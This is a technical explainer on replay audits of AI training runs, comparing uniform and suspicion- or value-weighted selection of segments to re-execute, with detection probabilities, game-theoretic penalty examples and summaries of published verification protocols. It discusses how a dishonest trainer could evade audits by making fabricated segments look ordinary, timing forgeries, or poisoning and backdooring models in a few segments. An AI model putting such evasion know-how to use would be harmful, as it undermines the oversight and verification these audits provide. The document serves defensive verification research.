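# Uniform and suspicion-weighted selection of training segments for replay

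## The replay audit and the choice it leaves open

A replay audit checks whether a developer trained an AI model as declared. The developer logs the training run, and a verifier later re-executes parts of it and compares the results with the log. Re-executing everything would take about as much computation as the original training, so the verifier replays only a small share. It can choose parts uniformly at random, or it can favour parts that look odd in the log, for example because of a sudden large change in the weights, a spike in the loss or a restart. Favouring the odd parts should catch careless fraud sooner, but a developer who knows the rule can make the faked parts look ordinary. The choice depends on whether catching careless fraud sooner is worth a lower chance of catching a developer who knows the rule.

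### Steps, checkpoints and segments

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, and large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In each step, the trainer's machines take a batch of data and measure how badly the model does on it (the loss). They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. A routine called the optimizer uses the gradient to work out how much to change each weight.

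A step has only two inputs: the training state that the previous step left behind, and the batch. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, write it as

T_i : (S_{i−1}, x_i) → S_i

with S for the state and x for the batch. Their list of what S has to hold is longer than one might expect. Besides the weights it includes the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, its step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets how far each step moves the weights), the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. Leave one of these out and a replay can wander off from weights that look perfectly right. So a checkpoint, for auditing purposes, is a saved copy of the whole state.

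The steps between two recorded checkpoints form a segment, whose length is a design decision. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of a language model's training. The model trained on 400 billion tokens (word fragments), at about 4.7 million per step, which makes roughly 850 segments. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used segments of up to 2,000 steps. At that length, it needed nearly 2,000 times less storage than saving every step, but each replay took much longer.

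A verifier can check a run one segment at a time because each segment depends on the rest of the run only through its starting checkpoint. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, use this to split a run into blocks that can be tested separately. If each block's end state follows from its start state, and each block starts exactly where the previous one ended, then the whole run follows from its first state. Testing the second condition takes almost no work, since the verifier only compares fingerprints of saved states. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, acknowledge that their protocol omits this test, so a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the final model of another.

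Two honest runs of the same recipe drift apart, so an auditor cannot judge a run by its end result alone. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that flipping a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. Replaying short segments also gets around this problem, because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint and discards all the drift accumulated before it.

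### One audit, in order

An audit begins before training, when the trainer declares the starting model, the data and the settings. The trainer then trains the model, saving a checkpoint at the end of every segment.

The trainer then commits to the log. It puts each checkpoint through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and combines the fingerprints pair by pair until one remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Handing over the root fixes the contents of the entire log without revealing them, and the trainer can later reveal one checkpoint and prove that it belongs to that log. This stops the trainer from replacing a checkpoint once questioning begins, but it doesn't prove that the log is true, because an invented checkpoint can be hashed just like a real one.

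The verifier chooses segments only after the log is fixed. If the trainer knew the choice earlier, it could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the draw to use randomness that does not yet exist when the log is fixed, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. Xia and colleagues specify a public randomness beacon for the same purpose. Revealing the draws in stages during training is also risky. In SciCheck's design, the trainer commits after every epoch (one pass through the data) and immediately learns that epoch's draws, so that it can delete the checkpoints the verifier doesn't need. Because the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer can tell when they have all been made and can then safely fake the rest of the run.

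For each chosen segment the trainer opens the starting checkpoint and the batches, and the verifier confirms that they match the commitment. Failing to produce them counts as failing the audit. The verifier then loads the checkpoint, runs the declared steps and measures how far the result lies from the recorded end state. Nguyen and colleagues divide that distance by the distance the weights travelled during the replay:

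e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w stands for the starting weights, w′ for the recorded end weights and ŵ for the replayed ones. The value of e is 0 if the replayed weights match the recorded ones perfectly, and exactly 1 if the trainer skipped the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends. The segment fails if e exceeds the tolerance.

Xia and colleagues ran such an audit on a model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five, and planted three violations: a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the size of the weight change at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the log was sealed, the verifier drew ten steps, partly at random and partly with a preference for odd-looking ones, and began replaying each from an earlier checkpoint. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the log recorded a weight change of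 zero but the replay produced about 0.085, so the verifier ended the audit with a rejection. The audit replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so the saving is modest on a run this short.

The verifier needs a tolerance because rounding can make even an honest replay end slightly off the recorded state. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), since each addition rounds before the next begins, and a graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes in its own pattern. Differences can come from software, which may order the operations differently, or from the chips themselves, and *Hawkeye* (2026) separates the two. Nguyen and colleagues set their tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw when replaying their own honest segments. For one type of network, whose operations reproduced badly,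 this gave tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84, on a scale where 1 means that the trainer did nothing. One segment with 35 genuine steps out of 50 scored 0.58 and passed.

Some developers remove the noise instead. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on matching hardware, and their method added 13 to 50 percent to the training time of a seven-billion-parameter model. Donaghy and colleagues got exact agreement even between different makes of processor, but used about five times the resources of optimized training.

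### Who would audit, and for what

Most working systems serve a client who pays someone else to train a model. In Xia and colleagues' system, the client or a delegate replays the segments. Jin and colleagues consider providers who will not show the client their model's weights. They run the replay inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor on the provider's side that outputs only the verdict. Su and colleagues have a committee replay the segments and require the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails a check.

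*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) was an early proposal for governments to use replay to enforce rules on large training runs. Shavit had in mind both a domestic regulator and treaty inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Specialized AI chips would log occasional snapshots of the weights they held, and the developer would have to account for each snapshot with a training transcript containing the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The inspectors would first receive only hashes of the transcript. The developer would later reveal the transcript itself inside a small computing cluster that both sides trust.

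Shavit argued that re-running whole transcripts was unworkable because of secrecy, cost and hardware noise, and because a developer might construct a second, false transcript ending in the same weights. He turned to Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who owns a model. It replays only selected segments, and its original rule selects those with the largest weight changes.

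In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed the narrower problem of proving which data went into a model, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They argued against full replay because a government that re-ran all training would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. In their scheme, statistical tests that need less computation cover the whole run, and replay provides the ground truth for a suspicious segment. The version that needed the least computation added 1.3 percent to that of the original training. They did not claim that their checks were provably robust, and presented them as a first proposal for others to attack.

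Treaty verification has remained largely theoretical since. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) include partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre among their options, and judge that the vast majority of the mechanisms they survey need years of research before they can be used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe replaying training between randomly sampled pairs of adjacent checkpoints, and add that many of the technologies involved have yet to be built or stress-tested.

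What counts as a violation depends on who requests the audit. A provider trying to save money may skip steps, drop part of each batch, reuse old gradients or compute at lower precision than the contract requires. A developer hiding something from a regulator may train on undeclared data or leave out declared data. Either may alter settings such as the learning rate, or invent checkpoints with no training between them. All of these produce a fabricated segment, meaning one whose recorded end state does not follow from its recorded start under the declared procedure. Training on harmful data does not count if the trainer declares the data, since the replay will match.

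To catch a fabricated segment by replay, the verifier has to select that segment. As Xia and colleagues note, later steps can be correct continuations of a corrupted state, and replaying them from that state will show no error.

### The replay budget and the chance of detection

Let N be the number of segments in the run and s the replay budget, the number of segments the verifier can replay. Any selection rule gives each segment i an inclusion probability p_i, the chance that it is replayed. These N probabilities add up to the expected number of replays, which must equal s, so raising the probability of one segment means lowering it for others.

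The arithmetic is simplest when the verifier decides at random, independently for each segment, whether to replay it. The protocol in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) does this, using hidden randomness to decide at every training iteration whether to check it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest independent selection as a remedy for their epoch-by-epoch leak, because the choices in one epoch then give no information about those in the next. With this method, the number of replays varies somewhat around s from audit to audit.

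Suppose k segments are fabricated, and the trainer has fixed which ones before the draw. Suppose also that every fabricated segment fails when the verifier replays it (the segment that scored 0.58 is a reminder that this is an assumption). The verifier misses segment i with probability 1 − p_i. With independent draws the chance of missing all k is the product of these terms, so the detection probability is

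P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_k)

If all the inclusion probabilities equal the same p, this shrinks to 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a run of 1,000 segments with five fabricated and a budget of 50 replays, uniform selection gives every segment an inclusion probability of 0.05. The verifier then catches the fraud with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23 percent. The verifier could instead rank the segments by a suspicion score, a number computed from the log that measures how unusual each segment looks. If the 100 highest-scoring segments get an inclusion probability of 0.32 and the other 900 get 0.02, the expected number of replays is still 50. The detection probability rises to 1 − 0.68³ × 0.98², about 70 percent, if three of the five fabricated segments are among those 100. If none of them are, it drops to 1 − 0.98⁵, about 10 percent.

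### Two kinds of cheater

Which of those last two figures applies depends on how the trainer cheats. A crude cheater fabricates segments without regard to how they will score. For example, a trainer who skips a stretch of training and resubmits the old checkpoint leaves a weight change of zero in the log, which is easy to notice. An adaptive cheater knows the selection rule and fabricates segments that score as ordinary.

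In Xia and colleagues' design, a cheater can learn the selection rule without espionage, because the parties register the scoring formula, the size of the high-score group and the budget before training starts. Shavit expected verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. He also assumed a "covert adversary", one who breaks the rules only if they can still appear compliant. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya explains that such an adversary holds back when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This calculation should use the chance of detection that the cheater faces after choosing where to cheat.

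The verifier can respond with one of three policies. Uniform selection makes every set of s segments equally likely, so its detection probability depends on how many segments the trainer fabricates, not on which ones. Suspicion-weighted selection makes high-scoring segments more likely, or certain, to be selected. A hybrid policy uses part of the budget for uniform draws and the rest for high-scoring segments, which gives every segment a minimum inclusion probability, the uniform floor. The weighted rule in the example amounts to a hybrid with a floor of 0.02, because it spreads 20 of the 50 expected replays evenly over the whole run and adds the other 30 to the high-score group.

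## Drawing segments uniformly, and when stakes justify unequal odds

### The draw and its exact odds

Uniform selection is easy to carry out. Once the trainer has committed to the log, the verifier numbers the segments from 1 to N, shuffles the numbers using fresh randomness and replays the segments matching the first s numbers. The draw is without replacement, so no segment comes up twice. Every set of s segments is equally likely, and nothing the trainer wrote in the log affects which set is chosen.

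The detection probability comes from counting. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The verifier can draw C(N, s) different sets, and C(N − k, s) of them contain none of the k fabricated segments. If every fabricated segment fails its replay, the audit catches the trainer with probability

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With 10 replays in a run of 200 segments, the probability P of drawing at least one fabricated segment is 5.00 percent if the run contains one, 22.83 percent if it contains five and 40.85 percent if it contains ten. Selecting each segment independently with a 5 percent chance gives 5.00, 22.62 and 40.13 percent. The results differ slightly because each honest segment the verifier draws leaves the pool, which makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit a fabricated one.

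Ten replays are too few to reliably catch someone who fakes a twentieth of the run. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten fabricated segments, the verifier would have to replay 51 segments, about a quarter of the run. If only one segment were fabricated, the verifier would have to replay 190 for the same chance of catching it.

The chance of catching a violation on a longer run depends on whether the number of false records grows with the run. Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed to find a given share of false records does not rise with total computation. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks find at least one of them with 95.1 percent probability, whether there are ten thousand records or ten million. A fixed number of checks therefore works well against a trainer who skips a tenth of the training, but not against one who needs only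 a single bad segment. The chance of drawing that segment is s/N, which falls as the run grows unless the number of checks, s, grows in proportion.

Cutting the run into shorter segments has a similarly mixed effect. Halving the segment length lets the verifier replay twice as many segments with the same computation. A violation that filled one long segment now fills two short ones, which nearly doubles the chance of catching it when that chance is small. But tampering with a single step still touches only one segment, so the chance of catching it is still s/N.

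### Why no other rule does better in the worst case

Another rule may beat these odds for some placements of the fabricated segments, but never for all of them. To see why, take a verifier who always replays the same s segments. The trainer can place k fabricated segments in C(N, k) ways, and C(N − s, k) of those placements avoid the verifier's set. The verifier therefore misses a share

C(N − s, k) / C(N, k) = C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

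of all placements. (Both sides equal (N − k)! (N − s)! / (N! (N − k − s)!).) This share depends on how many segments the verifier replays, not on which ones.

A rule that chooses its set at random, whatever the odds, is a mixture of such fixed sets. Every set in the mixture misses the same share of placements, so the rule's probability of a miss, averaged over placements, equals that share. A rule that does better than average for some placements must do worse for others, and a trainer who knows the rule will choose one of those. Uniform selection has the same detection probability for every placement, so its worst case equals the average, and no rule can have a worst case above the average.

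Suppose the verifier distrusts the second half of a 200-segment run, and draws eight segments from that half and two from the first. If the second half contains five fabricated segments, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 34.7 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for ten uniform draws from the whole run. If the trainer puts all five in the first half, the chance is 9.8 percent.

The proof holds for each number k of fabricated segments, so the verifier doesn't have to guess k. It requires every *set* of segments to be equally likely, not just every segment. A verifier might pick a random starting point among the first 20 segments and replay every twentieth segment from there. Each segment then has a 5 percent chance of being replayed, as in the uniform draw. But if the trainer fabricates segments 3, 23, 43, 63 and 83, the verifier replays either all five or none, so the detection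 probability is 5 percent instead of 22.8 percent.

The result also depends on the trainer's goals and abilities. It assumes that the trainer can cheat in any segment and that the log looks the same to the verifier wherever the cheating took place. If fabricated segments leave traces in the log, a selection rule based on the log can draw different sets for different placements, and the averaging step no longer applies. Suspicion scores can improve detection only by using these traces, so they offer no improvement against a trainer who can make fabricated segments look ordinary.

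The proof also assumes that a violation is worth the same to the trainer in every segment and that every segment takes the same amount of compute to replay. If the compute differs, a verifier could raise the average detection probability by replaying more of the segments that need less, but the trainer would then do better to cheat in the others. Differences in the value of a violation matter more, because they justify unequal odds even when the trainer knows the selection rule.

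### Measured pass rates with ten replays

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with actual training runs. They used three kinds of small neural network: a multilayer perceptron that classified particle-physics data, a convolutional network that distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that learned to reproduce handwritten digits. They trained each kind at sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. They divided each run into 50-step segments and drew ten of them uniformly without replacement.

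The forger trained honestly for the first part of the run and then stopped. For every step after that, it committed the last genuine checkpoint again and filled the log with slightly noisy copies of statistics from its last real epoch. None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried caught these copies, so detection depended on replay.

If a share f of the run is fabricated, the probability that ten draws all miss the fabricated part is at most (1 − f)^10. The exact probability is slightly lower because segments are drawn without replacement. The table compares this bound with the share of fabricated runs that passed, out of 45 runs for each network and level of fabrication.

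| Share fabricated | Bound on passing | Perceptron | Autoencoder | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 31% | 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The convolutional network's pass rate stands out at 49 percent, or 22 of 45 runs. Nguyen and colleagues traced each of the 22 and found that in 21 of them, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment. The remaining run passed because of the partly genuine segment that scored 0.58.

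So the replays almost always worked, and the excess came from the draws. These runs had 83 segments, for which the exact chance of missing every fabricated one is 30 percent, but the draws missed them all in 47 percent of runs. Independent draws would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. With 45 runs, the estimate is still uncertain (the 95 percent interval for the pass rate is 35 to 63 percent), and the other two networks came close to the bound.

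Violations that affected the whole run were always caught. In these runs, the trainer flipped the signs of some gradients at every step or corrupted part of the training data. Every segment of such a run fails its replay, so drawing one segment would have been enough to catch the violation.

Ten draws are too few if a tenth of the run is fake. By the same formula, a verifier needs 29 draws to catch 95 percent of such runs. Replaying them would have taken one to four seconds on these tiny models. A trainer who tampers with just one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), is much harder to catch. Ten draws would find that segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the length of the run.

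Jin and colleagues calculated similar odds for larger models. Their system divides training by layer as well as by time, so the verifier can replay cells that each cover a few layers over a few steps. In one configuration, if the provider alters 10 percent of a model's parameters at a single step, replaying half of the cells has only a 50 percent chance of catching it. Halving the number of layers per cell raises that chance to about 75 percent, because the same tampering then affects more cells.

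Nguyen and colleagues' experiment supports the arithmetic of the draw, but the forgery it tested was easy to detect. The forger re-committed the same checkpoint, which gives an error of 1, above every tolerance in the experiment. The experiment did not include forgers who construct segments to pass replay, and a uniform draw does not make replay better at detecting such segments.

### Why several protocols draw at random

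The usual reason to draw segments uniformly is unpredictability. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a blockchain on which participants earn rewards by training models. The verifier draws stages of the training uniformly without replacement, using its own secret randomness, so that the trainer cannot guess them. They rejected the original Proof-of-Learning rule, which replays the largest weight changes, arguing that once the criteria for suspicion are fixed, cheaters can always look for attacks that get around them.

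They also lowered the goal. Their protocol does not have to catch every cheat, as long as cheating doesn't pay. The idea is easiest to see with one trainer and no rivals. Let R be the reward and M the cost of honest training. A trainer who does only a share ρ of the work passes a single random replay with probability ρ, so its expected profit is

ρR − ρM = ρ(R − M)

If the reward exceeds the cost, this is highest when ρ = 1. One replay is then enough to make honesty the best choice, even without a penalty.

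Competition gives trainers more reason to skip work, because a trainer who does so finishes sooner and is more likely to claim the reward first. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without any penalty, it is enough for the number of replays to grow with the logarithm of the number of stages. For 1,000 stages, a reward of twice the training cost and mild competition, their condition comes to 16 replays. If a trainer who fails the audit also pays a penalty comparable to the reward, the number of replays need not grow with the length of the run.

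Su and colleagues quantify the tradeoff between replays and penalties. Their protocol replays a fixed share of the segments, drawn after the provider has committed, using a seed derived from the commitments and later public randomness. For a fine-tuning run of a million steps divided into 500 segments, they calculate that replaying 1 percent of the segments requires a deposit of about $2,436 to make cheating unprofitable. At 5 percent the deposit drops to $493, and at 10 percent to $256, while the fee for the committee that does the replaying rises from $1.24 at 1 percent to $12.40 at 10 percent. The deposit minus the fee is inversely proportional to the share replayed. That share is the probability of detecting a single fabricated segment, so the deposits are large enough to make cheating unprofitable even for a provider who cheats only once.

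The uniform formula also applies to honest providers. If hardware noise would make R of an honest run's K segments fail, an audit of q segments wrongly rejects the run with probability 1 − C(K − R, q) / C(K, q). With one such segment among 500, replaying 25 gives a 5 percent chance of rejecting an honest provider. Replaying more segments therefore raises the chance of rejecting honest providers as well as dishonest ones, so a larger audit is practical only if false alarms on individual segments are very rare.

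Cankaya's design for rival states also has the verifier challenge random samples. In the simplest version, the verifier has hardly any basis for suspicion when choosing, because it holds only hashes of network traffic and doesn't know what kind of file each one covers. The monitored state may add labels, which would allow more targeted challenges, but the verifier has no reason to trust them until it has checked them. Cankaya expects random samples to suffice because a state that wants to cheat in secret must avoid being caught even once.

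### When some segments are worth more to a cheater

Uniform odds work well against a trainer who cheats to save computation, since skipping one segment saves about as much as skipping another. They work less well against trainers with other motives. For example, a trainer who wants to change what the finished model does may gain much more from tampering at one point in training than at another.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* deals with such a case in differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. The noise makes the model worse, so a company may be tempted to promise privacy and then cheat. In the attacks tested, the company forges gradients that push the model towards one trained without the noise. For each task, the attackers worked out when in training a forged step would move the final model furthest.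 This was 20 percent of the way through the run for the language-classification tasks and 10 percent for text generation.

The proposed remedy is value-aware checking, in which the verifier sets a separate checking probability for each step before training begins, while keeping the expected number of checks the same as under uniform checking. The product formula for independent draws then gives the detection probability.

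Suppose the verifier would otherwise check 10 percent of all steps. It could instead check 30 percent of the steps in the most valuable fifth of the run and 5 percent of the rest. The chance of detecting five forged steps in the valuable part then rises from 41 percent to 83 percent. The chance of detecting five forged steps elsewhere falls to 23 percent, but those forgeries also benefit the trainer less.

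A trainer may be able to lower a segment's suspicion score by writing a different log, because the score comes from the log. A segment's value depends instead on what a violation there would achieve. If the verifier weights segments by value, the trainer can avoid the heavily checked ones only by giving up the places where cheating would achieve the most, so the verifier can publish its weights without making them useless.

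Nobody has yet shown how much value-aware checking gains in practice. All the experiments in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* check every step with the same probability of 0.1. None of them includes a comparison in which the attacker forges steps at random times, so they don't measure how much an attacker gains from good timing. Attacks that forged fewer than 50 steps achieved little, whatever their timing. Checking every step with probability 0.1 would miss all of 50 fully forged steps only about once in 200 runs, so unequal odds could improve detection only slightly there. Unequal odds would matter more for a violation that needs only a few steps.

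Some violations can occur only in certain places, which gives the verifier even more reason to concentrate its checks there. Poisoned training data has to enter the model at its input, so Jin and colleagues suggest that a client who fears poisoning should check only the cells that contain the input layers. They calculated the effect for a language model with eight billion parameters and 2,048 training examples, a tenth of them poisoned. Checking 20 percent of all cells, drawn uniformly, catches the poisoning 35.9 percent of the time. Checking half as many cells, all of them at the input, raises this to 97.8 percent.

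The improvement is so large because few cells contain the input. The model has 32 layers and each cell covers four, so about one cell in eight is an input cell. A tenth of all cells is therefore enough to cover roughly four-fifths of the input cells. A verifier who replays the whole model over each segment can't reduce the work this way, since every segment includes the input.

Jin and colleagues recommend checking one cell at each training step to catch a provider who secretly swaps in a different model, and a few random cells to catch one who skips training. Each strategy suits one threat and may miss another. For example, a client who checks only input cells cannot catch a provider who alters weights in the deeper layers. They answer that the provider doesn't know which threat the client has in mind. Their approach therefore depends partly on secrecy, unlike sampling weights based on the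 value of every possible violation.

### Working out the odds from the stakes

The effect of value weights is easiest to see in a small example. A run has 100 segments, and the trainer is considering a single violation. It would be worth 1 to the trainer in 90 of the segments and 5 in the other ten. If the verifier replays the segment in question, the trainer loses the gain and pays a penalty of 20. For a segment with value v and inclusion probability p, the trainer's expected gain is

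(1 − p)v − 20p

which is zero when p = v / (v + 20). The verifier therefore needs to replay each of the 90 ordinary segments with probability 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and each of the ten valuable ones with probability 5/25, or 20 percent. The expected number of replays is 90/21 + 10/5, or about 6.3.

With equal odds, every segment would need the 20 percent chance of replay that the valuable ones require, for a total of 20 replays. If the verifier used equal odds but ran only 6.3 replays, the trainer would have an expected gain of about 3.4 from cheating in a valuable segment.

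Trying several violations at once does not help the trainer if the verifier decides independently whether to replay each segment, even though the penalty applies only once however many violations the verifier finds. Write L for the penalty. The chance of escaping with violations worth v₁, v₂ and so on is the product of the terms L / (L + vᵢ), and the trainer comes out ahead only if that chance times (L + v₁ + v₂ + …) exceeds L. It never does, because (1 + v₁/L)(1 + v₂/L)⋯ expands to 1 + v₁/L + v₂/L + … plus further terms that are never negative. For instance, two violations in valuable segments have an expected gain of −0.8.

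This assumes that the gains add up. A backdoor may need poisoned data in dozens of segments before it works, so the segments can be very valuable together but worth almost nothing individually. The verifier then has to work out the odds of drawing at least one segment from the set. These are often better than the odds of drawing one particular segment, since a larger set contains more segments that could be drawn.

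If the budget is too small for 6.3 replays, the verifier can still minimize the trainer's largest expected gain from cheating. With four expected replays, it would check each ordinary segment with a probability of about 2.4 percent and each valuable one with a probability of 18 percent, which leaves an expected gain of 0.49 wherever the trainer cheats. Four replays with equal odds would leave an expected gain of 4 in the valuable segments.

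The size of the penalty changes the number of replays much more than it changes the advantage of weighting. With a penalty of 5, value weights require 20 replays and equal odds require 50. With a penalty of 100, they require 1.4 and 4.8. Very large penalties would make almost any audit sufficient, but the trainer must be able to pay them. Zhao and colleagues make this point about deposits, which the trainer must put up before it starts.

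Independent decisions also make the workload unpredictable. In the example, the verifier expects 6.3 replays but may easily do three or ten. It can avoid this by drawing exactly two of the ten valuable segments and either four or five of the ordinary ones, choosing five about 29 percent of the time. Each segment's inclusion probability is unchanged, and the total is always six or seven.

The hard part is estimating the values. Suppose the verifier treats a segment as ordinary when a violation there is really worth 5. It then replays that segment with 4.8 percent probability, and the trainer can expect to gain 3.8 by cheating there. A trainer who understands the training process better than the verifier will look for exactly such segments. Equal odds are safer when the verifier cannot tell which segments are worth more.

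## Building a suspicion score and measuring what it catches

A suspicion score relies on traces of fabrication, which could appear in how far the weights moved, how the loss changed, how large the gradients were, or where the run restarted.

### What each signal can show

A segment's weight change is the distance between its starting and ending weights. It is zero for a skipped segment and very large if the trainer joined two unrelated runs. A higher learning rate than declared also makes it larger. A trainer who runs only half the declared steps is harder to spot, because the weight change falls to half its usual size if all the steps point the same way, and to about 71 percent if they point in random directions.

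The loss normally falls slowly, with small ups and downs because some batches are harder than others. A sudden jump may mean that the trainer switched to other data, corrupted the labels or swapped in another model. The trainer measures each step's loss before updating the weights, so a false update first shows up in the next step's loss.

The gradient norm, which is the overall size of the gradient, can reveal a trainer who scales gradients up or suppresses them, but not one who flips the signs of some entries, because flipping a sign leaves the size unchanged. Many trainers clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a limit, so the log has to record whether the norm was measured before or after clipping.

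A restart is a point where the run stopped and resumed from a saved checkpoint. A dishonest trainer can use it to change the data or settings, or to excuse missing records. Its traces include a jump in the data position, optimizer running averages that reset to zero, and a learning rate that climbs again from near zero. Few scoring rules use restarts directly. Xia and colleagues come closest, with an optional signal that measures how far the run advances through the data at each step.

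The verifier can compute the weight change itself, but only from checkpoints that the trainer has opened, because the commitment contains only fingerprints. Opening every checkpoint would be a heavy burden in a large run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six openly released language models from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, which saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The largest model trained for 450,000 steps and its final weights take up 758 gigabytes, so the weights of all 1,800 checkpoints would take up about 1.4 petabytes, not counting the optimizer state. The team deleted most older checkpoints, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps.

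It takes less work for the trainer to report every weight change and the verifier to check a few of them by subtracting one checkpoint from another. Checking a reported loss takes more work because the verifier has to run the model on the batch, and checking a gradient norm takes most of the computation in a training step. Both of these checks also require the weights at that exact step, so between checkpoints the verifier has only the trainer's figures until it replays the segment.

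Because committed figures can still be false, Xia and colleagues use them only to decide where to replay, never to accept or reject a run. Their replay recomputes the figures as well as the weights. In the run with three planted violations, the trainer reported a loss of 1.567 at step 19, and the replay gave 1.317. The verifier can therefore catch a trainer's false figure, but only if it happens to replay that step.

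### Replaying the largest weight changes

The first rule of this kind uses only weight changes, which the verifier computes itself. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer encrypts the entire log, including the checkpoints, so that only the verifier can read it. The verifier first checks where the initial weights came from. It then measures the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and replays the segments with the Q largest distances in each epoch. A run of E epochs therefore needs Q × E replays.

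Jia and colleagues give three reasons for the rule. Replaying only a few segments saves the verifier computation. Honest updates tend to be small, since large ones could overshoot the weights that training is meant to reach. They also expect a cheater's errors to be easiest to detect in large updates, because forging a log with little computation involves either training briefly at a high learning rate or leaving a gap somewhere.

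They tested the rule on a thief who has stolen a finished model and wants to prove ownership. The thief fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch to produce a genuine log for the end of the run, then briefly trains a new model from random weights to produce one for the beginning, and joins the two. Every step is genuine except the one at the join, where the weights jump from the new model's to the stolen model's.

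The experiments used two image classifiers, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. At the join, the weights moved about as far as the distance between two independently trained models, much further than in any honest step. With a checkpoint at every step, replaying only the largest update in each epoch, 200 replays in total, was enough to find the join. Replaying 200 steps chosen at random would find it with a probability of 1 in 390.

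This is a strong result for targeting, but this fraud requires one huge step, which is the kind of step the rule selects. A skipped segment has the smallest possible weight change, so it ranks last, and the verifier would replay it only after every other segment in the epoch. Later work also defeated the rule with forgeries designed to evade it.

### Scoring distance from the median

Xia and colleagues' score uses two figures that the trainer reports for each step i: the loss change d_i = |L_i − L_{i−1}|, where L is the loss, and the size u_i of the weight change. The first step has no earlier loss, so its loss change is defined as zero. The score counts unusually small values as well as unusually large ones.

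The two figures have different scales, so the score has to convert them to a common unit before adding them. For a list of values v, let m be the median. The unit is

b = 1.4826 × median of |v_j − m|

which is the median distance from the median, known as the median absolute deviation, times a constant. The constant makes b equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. An ordinary standard deviation would grow if the list contained a few extreme values, which would then look less extreme. The median absolute deviation hardly changes. The score of step i is

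a_i = |d_i − m(d)| / b(d) + |u_i − m(u)| / b(u)

If more than half the values are identical, b is zero, and the verifier divides by the range of the values instead. A figure that never varies adds nothing to the score. The verifier sorts the steps from highest to lowest score, with the earlier step first in a tie. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, the top 15 percent form the high-score group.

The table applies the formula to eight invented steps with a falling learning rate. The trainer used four times the declared learning rate at step 4 and skipped the update at step 6.

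| Step | What the trainer did | Loss | Loss change | Weight change | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 2.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 | Honest | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 3 | Honest | 1.96 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 4 | Learning rate × 4 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 5 | Honest | 2.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 6 | Skipped update | 2.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.8 | 5 |
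| 7 | Honest | 1.97 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 7 |
| 8 | Honest | 1.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 4 |

Both columns have a median of 0.07 and a median absolute deviation of 0.03, so the unit for each is about 0.044. At step 4, the weight change is 0.21 above its median, which adds 4.7 to the score. The loss change is 0.03 below its median, which adds 0.7.

Fifteen percent of eight steps, rounded up, is two, so the high-score group is steps 4 and 5. Step 5 is honest but scores high because the oversized update at step 4 disturbed the next loss. Step 1 comes third, mainly because its loss change is zero by definition. The skipped update comes fifth, behind three honest steps. The largest-updates rule would also rank step 4 first, but would rank the skipped update last.

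### Why honest runs score high

In the eight invented steps, only the fraud disturbs the signals. Real runs contain many events that disturb the same signals without involving fraud, and some are planned.

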